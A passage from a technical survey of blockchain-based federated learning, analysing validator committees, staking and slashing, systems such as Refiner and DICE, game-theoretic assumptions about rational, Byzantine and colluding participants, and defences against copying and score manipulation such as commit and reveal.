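| 15 | 0.42% | 35% | 1,500 |
| 21 | 0.10% | 9% | 2,100 |
| 31 | 0.009% | 0.9% | 3,100 |

If 20% of validators are dishonest, tripling the committee from 7 to 21 triples the testing and makes a dishonest majority about 34 times less likely. If 40% are dishonest, the larger committee helps much less, reducing the risk from 29% to 17%. Drawing from a small pool also reduces the risk slightly. For a committee of seven drawn from 50 validators, ten of them dishonest, the risk is 2.3% instead of 3.3%.

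If the contract slashes whoever votes with the minority, four dishonest members in a committee of seven can approve a bad update and also take the deposits of the three honest members. The contract has no way to distinguish this from four honest members punishing three dishonest ones.

A system can also require more than a simple majority. *Blockchain-Enabled Federated Learning* (2025) describes BlockDFL, in which a small random committee votes using a variant of practical Byzantine fault tolerance, a protocol that requires more than two thirds of participants to agree. If a committee of seven needs five votes to adopt a result, dishonest members have enough votes to force one through in only 0.47% of draws. But three dishonest members can block any honest result, and a committee has at least three in 14.8% of draws.

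If validators report scores rather than yes-or-no votes, the system can use the median score, as in *Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025). Suppose four honest members score an update at 0.78, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82, and a dishonest one reports 0.10. The average drops to 0.66, but the median is 0.80. The median protects against a dishonest minority, but a dishonest majority can still control it.

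### Refiner: one committee, one test set

*Refiner* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is an early system that runs on Ethereum and uses a randomly drawn committee of validators. The requester supplies the rewards and shares encrypted test data with the committee. A device can register as a worker or a validator, but not both, and the draw favours validators with larger account balances.

Each validator tests every update on the requester's data and discards those whose error exceeds a limit the requester set in advance. It averages the rest, weighted by data size, into a new model. It then calculates each worker's contribution by leaving out that worker's update, averaging again and measuring how much the error changes. With five workers, each validator runs 11 tests: five of single updates, one of the combined model and five of the models with one worker missing. With 100 workers, it would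 run 201.

Each validator records its results and the location of the new model in a document called a manifest. The contract adopts the manifest that the majority submitted, shares the validators' reward equally among those who agreed with it, and pays workers according to the contributions it lists. Refiner also deals with requesters who might take the final model without paying, by combining retrieval and payment in a single transaction.

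The majority rule works only if honest validators produce the same manifest. Different types of graphics card can round numbers differently, and even a tiny difference in the combined model changes its hash. Two honest validators could therefore appear to disagree. Under Refiner, all validators would need to run the calculation in exactly the same way.

Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the system with five workers and eight validators on a private Ethereum network, using images of handwritten digits. If a worker trained on shuffled labels, the validators rejected its update and the worker earned nothing. In this version, dishonest validators lose only their reward, since there is no deposit to slash. Zhang and colleagues state that the system is secure as long as most of the committee is honest. As the table above shows, a small committee will not meet that condition in every round.

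### Voters who can lose their tokens

Nanqing Dong, Zhipeng Wang and colleagues added deposits in *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain*. Each round, some participants are randomly chosen to train (proposers) and others to judge (voters), and both groups must stake tokens. The proposers' updates are combined into one model, and each voter tests only the combined model, on its own private data. A voter accepts the model unless the model's score has dropped by more than 5% since the previous round. For example, if the previous score was 0.80, the voter accepts a score of 0.76 or higher.

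If the majority accepts, the proposers keep their stakes and share any tokens that earlier proposers lost. If the majority rejects, the system goes back to the old model and all the proposers lose their stakes. Voters on the losing side forfeit their stakes to the winning side. For example, if seven voters stake 10 tokens each and the vote is five to two, the two lose 20 tokens in total and each of the five gains 4.

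Testing only the combined model takes far fewer tests than testing each update separately. In experiments by Dong and colleagues with 50 participants, five proposers trained and 45 voters tested the result in each round, which took 45 tests instead of 225. But the voters couldn't tell which proposer had degraded the model, so the system slashed honest proposers along with malicious ones. If 10 of the 50 participants are malicious, an honest proposer has a 61% chance of being in a round with at least one of them. With 20, the chance is 89%.

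Such rounds are not always rejected, since a few bad updates may not lower the score enough. With 10% malicious participants, voters accepted everything until about round 32. But when many participants were malicious and the stakes were high, honest proposers also ran out of tokens sooner. Each participant started with 64 tokens, so with a stake of 32, two rejected rounds could leave an honest participant with none.

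Dong and colleagues trained one model to predict loan defaults and another to recognise ten diseases in chest X-rays. Malicious proposers trained on wrong labels but kept their updates close to the previous model to avoid standing out. The table gives the final scores. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 on the X-ray task is no better than guessing.

| Malicious participants | Loans, no defence | Loans, with voting | X-rays, no defence | X-rays, with voting |
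|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.963 | 0.965 | 0.677 | 0.683 |
| 20% | 0.946 | 0.969 | 0.640 | 0.688 |
| 30% | 0.801 | 0.952 | 0.594 | 0.676 |
| 40% | 0.709 | 0.955 | 0.483 | 0.673 |

With no malicious participants, ordinary federated averaging scored 0.975 on loans and 0.695 on X-rays. Voting therefore made little difference when one participant in ten was malicious, but it prevented most of the damage when four in ten were.

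In these experiments, malicious participants sent bad updates but voted honestly. Dong and colleagues justified this with a theorem that dishonest voters lose stake on average. If a share r of the voters is malicious, each of them loses its stake s when r is below half and gains s × (1 − r)/r when r is above half. The average over all values of r from 0 to 1 is a loss of about 0.31s. This average treats malicious shares of 10% and 90% as equally likely, even though Dong and colleagues also assume that malicious participants are a minority.

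The experiments didn't need this calculation, because at most 20 of the 50 participants were malicious and 45 voted, so the malicious side could never have won a vote. In a separate test where all proposers were honest, malicious voters lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds. But a system that used seven voters to save work would face the odds in the earlier table, and these experiments don't cover that case.

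*Cortex-FL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) builds on this scheme in a system where AI agents recruit partners and negotiate terms for people who want to train a model together. Smart contracts handle the stakes, roles, rounds, rewards and slashing. Voters check that the files they receive have the right format and contain no invalid numbers, then combine and test them. The system keeps the files in cloud storage and checks them by their hashes, whereas Dong and colleagues put the updates on the chain, which took about 29 megabytes for 50 participants with a small model.

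### DICE: dividing the checking into a tree

DICE has a large pool of validators, each of which does only a small part of the checking. It arranges the work as a tree. Each task at the bottom tests one worker's update, each higher task combines the results of two tasks below it, and the task at the top produces the new model. With 100 workers, there are 100 testing tasks and 99 combining tasks.

Many validators can't fit a large model on their graphics cards, so DICE also cuts the model into slices, each with its own tree. The requester builds a small substitute for the layers outside the slice, and the validator tests the slice with this substitute. With three slices, 100 workers generate up to 597 tasks. Lin and colleagues recommend that each validator do at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ tasks, where n is the number of workers, which is seven tasks for 100 workers.

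If validators agree on an ordinary task, the contract accepts the result without a vote. A committee votes on the top task of each tree and on any other task where two validators disagree. Those with larger stakes are more likely to be drawn for the committee. Members must redo all the tasks below a disputed one before their votes count, which prevents them from settling the dispute by guessing.

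A validator could still do easy tasks and skip the rest, so the contract also makes spot checks. Once enough validators have done seven tasks each, it assigns each of them seven more at random. In the main experiment with 100 workers, this required 1,036 validators, at least 449 of them honest under the system's assumptions. The probability that one honest validator misses a particular task is 1 − 7/597, or about 98.8%. The probability that all 449 miss it is (1 − 7/597)^449, or roughly 0.5%.

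The security proof assumes that honest validators hold more than two thirds of the staked money. No validator may stake more than 1.5 times the minimum, so the dishonest validators, who hold less than a third of the money, must also make up less than half of all validators. Under these conditions, Lin and colleagues prove that the chance of a corrupted result for a given task in a given round stays below any limit the requester chooses, provided there are enough validators and votes. Their target for this chance is one in a trillion.

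To keep costs down, the experiments used a looser limit of one in 100 on the chance of corruption, which required 1,173 validators. By the paper's formula, a limit of one in a trillion would take 7,029. The limit applies to each task, and a round can have up to 597 tasks, so a 1% limit doesn't guarantee that even one round will be free of corruption. The actual risk was probably much lower, because committees had 891 votes on average and needed about 421 to adopt a result, while the 20% of validators that were malicious could expect only about 178.

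Lin and colleagues tested DICE on nine image and text tasks, with 20% of the workers and 20% of the validators malicious. The final models reached 96.1% to 99.1% of the score they would have reached if all participants had been honest and had unlimited hardware. Malicious participants earned no rewards. Each validator loaded 3.5% as many models as under full checking in the image tasks, and 6% as many in the text tasks.

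DICE raises its quality threshold as the model improves. When Lin and colleagues kept the threshold fixed, malicious workers collected 9% to 11% of the workers' rewards. A fixed threshold that is strict in the first round becomes easy to meet later, when even a damaged update scores better than the original model.

Dishonest validators can also profit from starting disputes, because disputes give them time to complete more tasks and earn more. The penalty for a wrong result is therefore always larger than the reward money at stake in disputed tasks. If the round's validator budget is 100 and a fifth of the tasks are in dispute, the penalty is 10 + 20 = 30, while the most anyone could gain is 20. Honest validators did about 90% of all tasks without the penalty and 6% to 11% with it, the same as when everyone was honest. Lin and colleagues programmed the malicious validators to start disputes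 only when it was profitable. The experiment therefore shows that the penalty is large enough to deter validators who weigh the cost, but it doesn't show whether the penalty would deter those who don't care about the cost.

The deposit could deter validators. Each validator in the image experiments staked 8.91 ether, and the 1,173 validators shared a reward of 1 ether per round. Split evenly over 100 rounds, that comes to 0.085 ether each, or less than 1% of the deposit, before electricity costs. The ether was free on the private test network, but on a public chain rational validators would compare this return with what they could earn by putting the same money elsewhere.

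### Whose test data?

All of these verdicts depend on the data that validators use for testing. In Refiner and DICE, the requester provides this data, so everyone applies the same standard and honest validators should reach the same result. The requester also knows what it wants the model to do. But it can skew the data, and in DICE it also sets the initial threshold and builds the substitute layers. Lin and colleagues assume that a rational requester has no reason to cheat, since it wants a good model. A validator could also leak the test data to a worker, who could then train on it and get a high score without learning anything useful.

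If voters use their own private data, as in Dong and colleagues' scheme, nobody has to share test data and a worker can't easily prepare for the test. But honest voters can disagree, as in Toyoda and colleagues' contest. In Sun and colleagues' demonstration, four computers trained a model to recognise cats, dogs, birds, ships and trucks, and the organiser's training data contained only cats and dogs. Each voter approved a new model only if it reduced the error on that voter's own data.

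Suppose an update raises the model's accuracy on ships from 20% to 60% but lowers it on cats from 80% to 78%. A voter who has only pictures of cats sees the model get worse and rejects the update. A voter with equal numbers of cats and ships sees accuracy rise from 50% to 69% and accepts it. If most voters have only cats, the system rejects the update and may slash an honest worker for training on data that most voters lack.

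A tolerance like the 5% that Dong and colleagues allow would let this update through, but it would give attackers the same leeway. Dong and colleagues found that the scores swing widely if the tolerance is too small, and that the system fails to remove most malicious participants if it is too large. Their X-ray data varied between participants, but they limited the task to the ten most common diseases so that every participant could have examples of each. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when voters have never seen the disease that an update helps to recognise.

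Other research confirms that this is a general problem. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) notes that honest participants with unusual data are hard to tell apart from attackers, since both send updates that differ from the rest. *Federated Behavioural Planes* (2024) points out that accuracy and error depend heavily on the choice of test data. It tested a score based partly on how participants' models reach decisions, leaving one honest participant's data out of the test set. That participant still scored within the range of the other honest ones and clearly apart from an attacker who sent noise.

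*FLShield* (2023) has validators report the effect of an update on each class separately instead of giving one overall score. In the example above, both voters would report that accuracy on cats fell by two points, and the one with ships would also report that accuracy on ships rose by 40. This makes honest reports much easier to compare and false ones easier to spot. But a validator can't report on a class it has no examples of, so if only one participant has pictures of ships, no other validator can confirm the improvement.

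## What it means to assume that participants are rational

Better test data only helps validators who want to judge fairly. Both this and workers' willingness to train depend on motives, which designers usually assume. Lin and colleagues treat everyone in DICE as "untrusted, self-interested, yet rational players". Liang, Hua and colleagues (2026) assume that participants in *SettleFL*, a protocol that settles workers' pay on a public blockchain, "choose actions that maximize their own reward given the protocol's payoffs".

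### What the assumption says

Written as a formula, the assumption is that worker i picks the action a that maximises

E[Rᵢ(a)] − Cᵢ(a)

This is the utility formula U = R − C again, where E is the average over everything the worker can't control, such as which validators are drawn, how they vote and what the other workers do. An action can be anything the worker is able to do, including copying, lying about its data or staying out.

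This is narrower than the everyday meaning of "rational" because it considers only a participant's average payoff. A worker who avoids a profitable contest because a losing streak would leave it unable to pay its electricity bill violates the assumption, unless the designer includes risk aversion in the payoff formula.

The formula also includes only the payoffs the designer lists. Rewards are usually prizes and fees, but the list of costs varies. Witt and colleagues found computation, electricity, data collection and loss of privacy among the costs in the designs they reviewed. Only 12 of the 40 designs included a mathematical analysis of the incentives.

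The prediction depends on which costs the designer counts. In the ten-worker contest for a prize of 100, each worker spends 9 and makes an average profit of 1. A worker that values its lost privacy at 3 will stay out, but a designer who counts only computation will expect it to join.

Rational participants are also assumed to know the rules and the odds. Liang and colleagues model their protocol as a game of complete information, in which all players know one another's options and payoffs. A worker in the ten-worker contest would need to know the prize, its own costs, the number of competitors and how effort affects the votes.

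Finally, each participant has to predict the others' choices correctly. Putting in 9 units is the best choice if the other nine workers put in 81 in total. But a worker who expects 5 units from each of them should put in 22, and one who expects 20 from each should stay out. In a Nash equilibrium, every worker's expectations are correct.

Liang and colleagues use this assumption to show that their protocol is incentive compatible. In its cheaper version, the aggregator, who combines the updates and sets the rewards, posts a fingerprint of the reward list every round. Anyone who spots a false entry can challenge it and collect a penalty from the aggregator. They prove that it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest if all are rational and the penalty is larger than the gas cost of a challenge.

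This condition assumes that checking, which happens off the chain, is free. If checking costs even a cent, a participant who expects the aggregator to be honest does better by not checking. But if nobody checks, the aggregator can cheat without being caught. Whether honesty is an equilibrium can therefore depend on a cost so small that the designer may have left it out.

### Rational, honest, malicious and faulty

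Computer scientists used to sort the members of a network into those that work correctly and those that don't. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005) argued in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services* that this division fails when the members belong to different people, because any of them might cheat if they benefit from it. They were building a backup service in which users store copies of one another's files. Every user would like their own files stored without giving up disk space for anyone else's.

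Their Byzantine-Altruistic-Rational model, or BAR, has three classes:

- **Altruistic** participants follow the protocol exactly, even when it would pay to deviate. They are the honest participants of other papers.
- **Rational** participants maximise a utility function that the designer knows, and deviate only if they gain by it. If two actions pay the same, they follow the protocol.
- **Byzantine** participants may do anything, for any reason. Some are broken or misconfigured. Others pursue a goal that the designer doesn't know, such as harming the system.

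A saboteur can therefore be as calculating as any worker. It is Byzantine because the designer doesn't know what it wants and so can't predict what it will do. If a rival company would gain 50 from ruining the model, a deposit of 10 won't stop it. A deposit of 60 would stop it if the company were certain to lose the deposit, but the designer would need to know the company's gain to set the right amount.

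The table applies the model to five cases.

| Participant | What drives it | Class | Would different payments change its behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker copies another's update | Saving the cost of training | Rational | Yes |
| A rival firm poisons the model | A gain outside the mechanism | Byzantine | Only if the penalty exceeds that gain |
| A hospital trains because it needs the model | Better care for its patients | Depends on whether the designer counts this benefit | Partly |
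| A phone owner never changes the settings | Habit | Altruistic | No |
| A device crashes | Nothing | Byzantine | No, though its owner might maintain it better |

The prediction for the hospital depends on which payoffs the designer counts. Suppose training costs it 4 and adds 1 to its expected reward, but its records improve the model in a way that is worth 5 to its patients. The hospital will train, although the usual formula predicts that it won't. If the other participants' data would produce an equally good model, the hospital's patients gain nothing from its training, and it may free-ride.

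*A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang, Peng and Wong, 2024) describes two problems among organisations that train a model for their own use. Some contribute very little but still receive an accurate model, and some are business competitors who don't trust each other or any outsider to run the process.

The word "altruistic" is misleading for the phone owner, who may not know that the phone is training anything. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, suggest "obedient" instead, because such people just follow the protocol. Most users of the file-sharing program BitTorrent, for example, go on uploading after their download finishes. Obedience helps the system only while the standard software follows the protocol. If someone distributed a version that skipped the training, the owner would become a free-rider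 without noticing.

Real networks contain some participants who fit the assumption of rationality and some who don't. Abraham and colleagues cite studies of Gnutella, an early file-sharing network, where almost 70% of users shared no files and the top 1% of sharing computers supplied nearly half of the responses. The assumption predicts the behaviour of the users who shared nothing well, but it doesn't explain why anyone shared. Abraham and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy providing others with music, and that some unexpected behaviour comes from faulty computers or from users who don't understand the software.

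A smart contract can't detect why a worker returned the model unchanged. The worker may be saving electricity or trying to slow the training down, or its software may have failed. The contract can refuse to pay in all three cases, but only the worker who was saving electricity will respond by training next time.

Lin and colleagues blur this distinction by calling participants rational while listing poisoning, copying and failing to respond because of a crash as malicious behaviour. Copying fits the assumption because it saves money, but crashes and poisoning that earns nothing do not.

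### The argument for competition, premise by premise

Toyoda and colleagues hold that competition keeps workers honest. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Workers do whatever earns them the most within the mechanism.
2. An update's score rises with the training behind it, and nothing else raises the score more cheaply.
3. Validators report the scores truthfully.
4. Every account belongs to a different person, and each person decides alone.
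5. Workers end up at the equilibrium that the designer calculated.

If all five are true, workers will train honestly and put in the equilibrium effort. If any is false, that conclusion no longer follows, though workers might still train for other reasons.

A worker who wants profit will choose the cheapest way to win, which is honest training only if the scores measure training well. Suppose that nine workers in the ten-worker contest pay 1 per unit of effort, while the tenth has obtained the test data. By tuning its update to that data, the tenth worker can raise its score as much as a unit of training would, at a cost of only 0.5.

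Under the contest formula, the cheating worker now puts in 49.9 units of tuning and wins 53% of the time. Each honest worker cuts its training from 9 units to 5 because it is less likely to win. The requester gets 45 units of real training instead of 90. If all ten workers cheat this way, each puts in 18 units of tuning and nobody trains. Competition makes the problem worse here because it discourages honest workers.

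The assumption that validators are honest is hard to reconcile with the assumption that participants seek profit, because validators are participants too. In Toyoda and colleagues' protocol, they are the next round's workers. A designer who makes both assumptions needs to explain why workers who seek profit would report truthfully as validators. The usual explanation is that truthful reports earn the most, for example because the contract pays validators who agree with the majority. But that is a separate argument, which only works if the other validators are truthful and the payment covers the cost of testing.

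Aiyer and colleagues could safely assume that every account had a different owner. They designed their service for 30 co-workers, 500 students in a dormitory and 50 non-profit organisations, with a trusted authority that controls who joins. But on a public blockchain, anyone can open as many accounts as they like.

They also assumed that rational participants don't collude, and classed those who do as Byzantine, even if they collude only for money. The service can tolerate at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members out of n, which is two in a group of ten. If two members of that group colluded, the service couldn't also tolerate a broken machine.

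Aiyer and colleagues explicitly assume that if a protocol provides a Nash equilibrium, all rational participants follow it. This premise matters most when there are several equilibria. The ten-worker contest has only one, so workers just have to find it. But the rule that pays two workers if their updates agree also has an equilibrium in which neither trains. There, the premise amounts to assuming that both workers will train, even though the equilibrium in which neither trains is more profitable for them.

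### How large a coalition can a mechanism resist?

A Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one participant acting alone. Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, an earlier paper with the same main title as the 2011 review, extended the idea to groups. A set of strategies is k-resilient if no member of any group of up to k participants can do better when the group changes its strategies together and everyone else carries on as before. In symbols, for every group C of at most k participants, every member i and every alternative τ that the group could choose,

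uᵢ(σ_C, σ₋C) ≥ uᵢ(τ_C, σ₋C)

where u is a participant's utility, σ_C is what the group is supposed to do and σ₋C is what the others do. With k = 1, this is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Under this definition, a deviation by a group counts even if only one member gains from it, because one person may have taken over several computers or may be threatening or paying the others. The 2011 review uses a weaker version, in which a deviation counts only if every member gains.

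Abraham and colleagues applied the 2006 definition to secret sharing, where several people each hold a piece of a secret and must combine the pieces to read it. They found a protocol that resists groups of up to n − 1 of the n participants if each would rather learn the secret than not. Those participants all want to learn the secret, whereas workers in a contest compete for the same prizes.

Suppose two workers in the ten-worker contest agree on their effort, while the other eight still put in 9 units each, or 72 in total. If the pair puts in z units between them, their joint profit is

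100 · z/(z + 72) − z

which is highest at z = √(100 × 72) − 72 = 12.9. Each of them puts in 6.4 units instead of 9, and together they earn 2.29 instead of 2. Split equally, that is 1.15 each instead of 1. Both gain, so the contest is not 2-resilient under either version of the definition. The table shows what happens with larger groups.

| Workers in the group | Effort per member | Profit per member | Total effort the requester gets |
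|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.00 | 90 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.15 | 85 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 1.42 | 79 |
| 5 | 4.4 | 2.17 | 67 |
| 8 | 3.1 | 4.14 | 42 |

A pair of colluders might not last. After they agree on 6.4 units of effort each, either one could secretly raise its effort to 10.1 and earn 1.31, leaving its partner with 0.83. Some economists therefore count only group deviations that the members would not themselves break. The eight outsiders might also respond to the collusion. If they treated the pair as a single competitor, the contest would settle into an equilibrium in which nine competitors earn 1.23 each, and the pair would have to split its 1.23.

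Neither weakness is much reassurance on a public blockchain, because one person can own both accounts. That person has no partner to betray, and the other workers may never find out that the accounts have the same owner.

The pair's gain is also small, at 0.29 per round. Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern point out that people may not bother to deviate for a small profit, especially if doing so means writing or installing new software. They describe a video-streaming system designed so that nobody can gain more than 10% by deviating. The pair in the contest gains 15%, and its gain adds up to 29 over 100 rounds, nearly a third of one prize.

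### When one participant does something strange

The 2006 paper also allows for up to t participants whose goals the designer doesn't know. The 2011 review describes the resulting property, called t-immunity, as a guarantee that whatever up to t participants do, they can't make those who follow the protocol worse off. In one of its examples, each member of a group gets 2 if everyone stays to bargain. Anyone who goes home gets 1, and anyone who stays after someone has left gets 0. Staying is the best choice for any coalition, but a single person who leaves makes everyone who stays worse off.

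The ten-worker contest isn't 1-immune either. Suppose one worker puts in 100 units and the other nine stay at 9. The total rises to 181, so each of the nine has about a 5% chance of winning instead of 10%. Its expected prize falls to 4.97 while its cost stays at 9, so a profit of 1 becomes a loss of about 4.

The worker who spends this much loses 45, so no rational participant would do it for the prize. But a rival who wants to drive the others away might, or someone who entered the wrong setting. If this worker's effort is above 9, the other workers are worse off, and if it is above 19, they lose money.

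Immunity concerns the participants' payoffs, which can rise when the model gets worse and fall when it gets better. The big spender doubles the training that the requester gets. If a device instead crashes and does no training, each of the other nine workers earns 2.11 rather than 1, but the requester loses 9 units of training. A mechanism could therefore be immune and still produce a poor model.

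Abraham and colleagues call a mechanism (k,t)-robust if it is k-resilient and t-immune, and if k colluders have nothing to gain even when t unpredictable participants help them. Often no mechanism can meet all three conditions.

Suppose a protocol asks a worker to send its update to a particular validator, and sending costs something. If the validator has crashed, the worker does better not to send it. Following a robust protocol has to be the worker's best choice whatever the unpredictable participant does, so this protocol isn't robust. This holds even for k = t = 1 and any number of participants. Participants in federated learning always have to send something, so no federated learning protocol can be robust in this sense.

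Aiyer and colleagues assume that rational participants expect as many Byzantine participants as the system allows, and expect them to do as much damage as possible. Under this assumption, following the backup protocol is a Nash equilibrium. The result also depends on their assumption that the benefit of a reliable backup greatly exceeds its cost.

The contest has no such margin. A worker who expects one competitor to spend 100 can't make a profit at any level of effort, so its best choice is to stay out.

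### Mechanisms that allow for mistakes

Economists reached a similar idea by studying people who make mistakes. Eliaz (2002), in *Fault Tolerant Implementation*, considers a planner who knows that up to k participants may be "faulty", but not who they are or what they will do. Faulty participants may misunderstand the rules, want to wreck the plan or have unusual preferences. He pictures participants in separate rooms, each receiving a message from the planner that recommends an action. Some may not read the message or understand it.

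The recommended actions form a k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium if following them is each participant's best choice whatever up to k faulty participants do, as long as the rest follow them too. With k = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With k = n − 1, where n is the number of participants, following the recommended actions is best whatever anyone else does.

Eliaz requires that following the protocol still be the best choice, while immunity requires that it still earn as much. The ten-worker contest fails Eliaz's test as well. If one worker crashes, each remaining worker faces eight competitors who put in 72 units in total. The best response is 12.9 units, which earns 2.29, compared with 2.11 for 9 units. If one worker puts in 100 units, the best response is to put in nothing.

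Eliaz proves that a planner can build a fault-tolerant mechanism for a wide range of goals if there are at least three participants and the number of faulty ones, k, is less than n/2 − 1, where n is the total number of participants. This allows up to three faulty participants out of ten, or two in a committee of seven. But the proof assumes that participants know one another's preferences, and strangers on a blockchain don't. It also shows only that a suitable mechanism exists, and a contest may not be suitable.

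The table applies the three tests to the contest and to simpler payment rules. In the two-worker examples, training costs 4 and each worker can only train or free-ride. The last rule relies on a check that accepts every trained update and rejects every untrained or copied one.

| Payment rule | Resists a colluding pair? | Immune to one unpredictable worker? | Tolerates one faulty worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
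| 10 each if two workers' updates agree | No | No | No |
| 20 for the better of two updates | No | Yes | Yes |
| 100 by raffle among ten workers | No | No | No |
| 10 for every update that passes a perfect check | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The prize of 20 fails only the first test, because both workers would earn more if they agreed to free-ride. The last rule passes every test because, unlike in a contest, no worker's pay depends on what the others do.

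## Rational participants who cheat

In practice, checks miss some cheating. A rational worker therefore compares the cost it would save by cheating with the money it would risk, and trains only if training pays more.

### When copying pays

A copy of another worker's update is harder to detect than an unchanged model because it scores as well as the original. Lin and colleagues note that this kind of free-riding may barely affect the model's performance. But the requester still pays two workers for one worker's training, and the model is never trained on the copier's data.

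Let R be the reward a worker expects if its update passes the check, and C the cost of training. Copying saves s of that cost, and the copier spends the remaining C − s on downloading and disguising someone else's update. The worker has also locked up a deposit D, and the check catches copiers with probability p. On average, a copier earns

(1 − p) × R − p × D − (C − s)

An honest worker earns R − C. Training pays better than copying when

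p × (R + D) > s

A copier that fails the check loses both the reward and the deposit, so the expected loss has to exceed the saving.

For example, a worker with a 30% chance of winning a prize of 100 has an expected reward of 30. If training costs 20 and copying costs 1, copying saves 19. Without a deposit, the check has to catch more than 19/30, or 63%, of copiers. With a deposit of 65, it only has to catch more than 19/95, or 20%.

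Checks also reject some honest work, so the requester should not simply demand a huge deposit and check very little. If q is the probability that honest work is rejected, the condition becomes (p − q) × (R + D) > s, because honest workers sometimes lose their deposits too. The table shows what happens to the same worker as the deposit grows.

| Deposit | Detection needed with no false alarms | Detection needed with 5% false alarms | Honest worker's profit with 5% false alarms |
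|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 68% | 8.50 |
| 20 | 38% | 43% | 7.50 |
| 65 | 20% | 25% | 5.25 |
| 160 | 10% | 15% | 0.50 |
| 350 | 5% | 10% | −9.00 |

With a deposit of 350, the check would deter copying even if it missed almost 90% of copiers, but honest workers would lose money and stay away.

The calculation also assumes that a copier expects the same reward as an honest worker. In a contest, a copier can improve its chance of a prize by copying the likely winner. If that chance rises from 30% to 50%, the expected loss has to exceed the extra 20 in expected reward plus the saving of 19. With a deposit of 65, the check then has to catch 34% of copiers instead of 20%.

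If a check finds two matching updates, the files don't show which worker did the training. The simplest rule is to favour whoever submitted first, but on a public blockchain a copier might see an update in time to submit a copy first.

### Commit and reveal

Commit and reveal prevents this by making workers fix their answers before they can see anyone else's. Witt and colleagues used it in their 2021 design, in which workers submit labels for a shared set of images:

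1. Each worker combines its answer with a random number, called a salt, and sends the contract only a hash of the two.
2. The contract stops accepting hashes once enough workers have committed or the time runs out.
3. Each worker publishes its answer and its salt.
4. The contract hashes them again and rejects any answer that doesn't match the worker's earlier hash.

Anyone who waits to see the answers in step 3 is too late to commit. The salt matters most when there are few possible answers, because without it every validator who votes "accept" would post the same hash, and anyone could recognise it.

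A copier could still post another participant's hash as its own, wait for that participant to reveal the answer and salt, and then reveal the same values. DICE prevents this by having each validator include its own blockchain address in the data it hashes. The same result then produces a different hash for every validator, so a copied hash fails in step 4.

Participants could also commit and then refuse to reveal, for example after seeing that their answer is in the minority. Witt and colleagues' contract slashes the deposit of any worker who doesn't reveal in time.

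Commit and reveal doesn't stop two workers from sharing an update privately before they commit, and their hashes look unrelated because their salts differ. It also doesn't stop a worker from making up an update or reusing an old one.

Copying has been a problem on Bittensor, a blockchain network where validators score computers called miners, and the scores determine how the network distributes new tokens. Validators and the people who back them with tokens receive 41% of what each subnetwork distributes. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a validator's share grows with its stake and with how closely its scores match the consensus over time. Because the scores are public, a validator can match the consensus by copying other validators instead of testing miners. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes this as free-riding and recommends commit and reveal, which keeps new scores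 hidden for a time.

Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) proposed hiding new scores for an interval, which makes copying unattractive "under appropriate conditions". Copiers can still use the scores from before the interval, but Taostats' *Commit Reveal 3.0* explains that doing so lowers their own score. The loss is small if miners' performance rarely changes. If only two miners in 100 get better or worse during the interval, the old scores are still right for the other 98.

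Opentensor's *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024) proposed using a larger penalty for copiers alongside commit and reveal. The penalty is meant to make copying less rewarding than either testing miners or handing one's stake to a validator who tests them. Handing over the stake saves work, but it leaves fewer people testing independently.

### Raising a score without better training

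Many designs divide rewards according to measured contribution, so a worker can also cheat by manipulating the measurement. *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, Biczok and colleagues, 2025) studies rational participants who want to raise their own score or lower a rival's without ruining the model.

In one study, five participants trained a model together, and one of them submitted an update adjusted to maximise its own score. When the participants had similar data, the attack raised the attacker's approximate Shapley value by 76% to 160% in a single round. When their data differed, the gain was 54% to 68%. Leave-one-out scores, which measure how much worse the model gets without a participant's update, rose by larger percentages, but from values close to zero.

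If workers share a fixed budget in proportion to their measured scores, even a moderate increase in one worker's score reduces the others' payments. For example, five workers with equal scores each get 20 from a budget of 100. If one doubles its measured score, it gets 33.3 and the others get 16.7 each.

The requester doesn't necessarily lose from this attack. The score rewards improvements on the test, so an update that maximises the score can also improve the model. Pejo and colleagues consider it an attack on the fairness of the rewards. Lowering a rival's score is more harmful because it hides a useful contribution, and the attacker has to limit the damage to the model.

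The attacker in these experiments had two advantages, since it saw the other participants' updates before submitting its own and had access to test data. It needed the full test set to raise its own score, but only 1% to 3% of it to lower a rival's. A commit-and-reveal scheme would remove the first advantage unless participants shared updates privately. Keeping the test data secret would remove the second, but then workers couldn't check their scores themselves.

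An earlier attack, *ACE* (2024), predicted the next combined model instead of using the other participants' updates. It targeted five evaluation methods. By default, the attacker was the participant with the lowest contribution, and it could raise its score without training on good data.

### Why validators stop checking

Deterring copiers requires validators who run the check. Validators are also rational, and testing costs them money. If almost every update is good, they will rarely find a bad one.

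Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) found in *Demystifying Incentives in the Consensus Computer* that rational blockchain miners have good reason to accept blocks without checking them, a problem they named the verifier's dilemma. Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* that Ethereum paid its miners nothing for verification. Checking a simple payment takes very little computation, but testing a large model can take a lot.

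Adding one validator to the copying example, with the worker's deposit at 65, shows how the dilemma arises. The validator earns 5 for each verdict and spends 1 if it runs the test. If the test exposes a copier, the validator also gets 50 from the copier's deposit. For simplicity, we assume the test never makes a mistake. The table lists the worker's profit first.

| | Validator tests | Validator approves without testing |
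|---|---|---|
| **Worker trains** | 10, 4 | 10, 5 |
| **Worker copies** | −66, 54 | 29, 5 |

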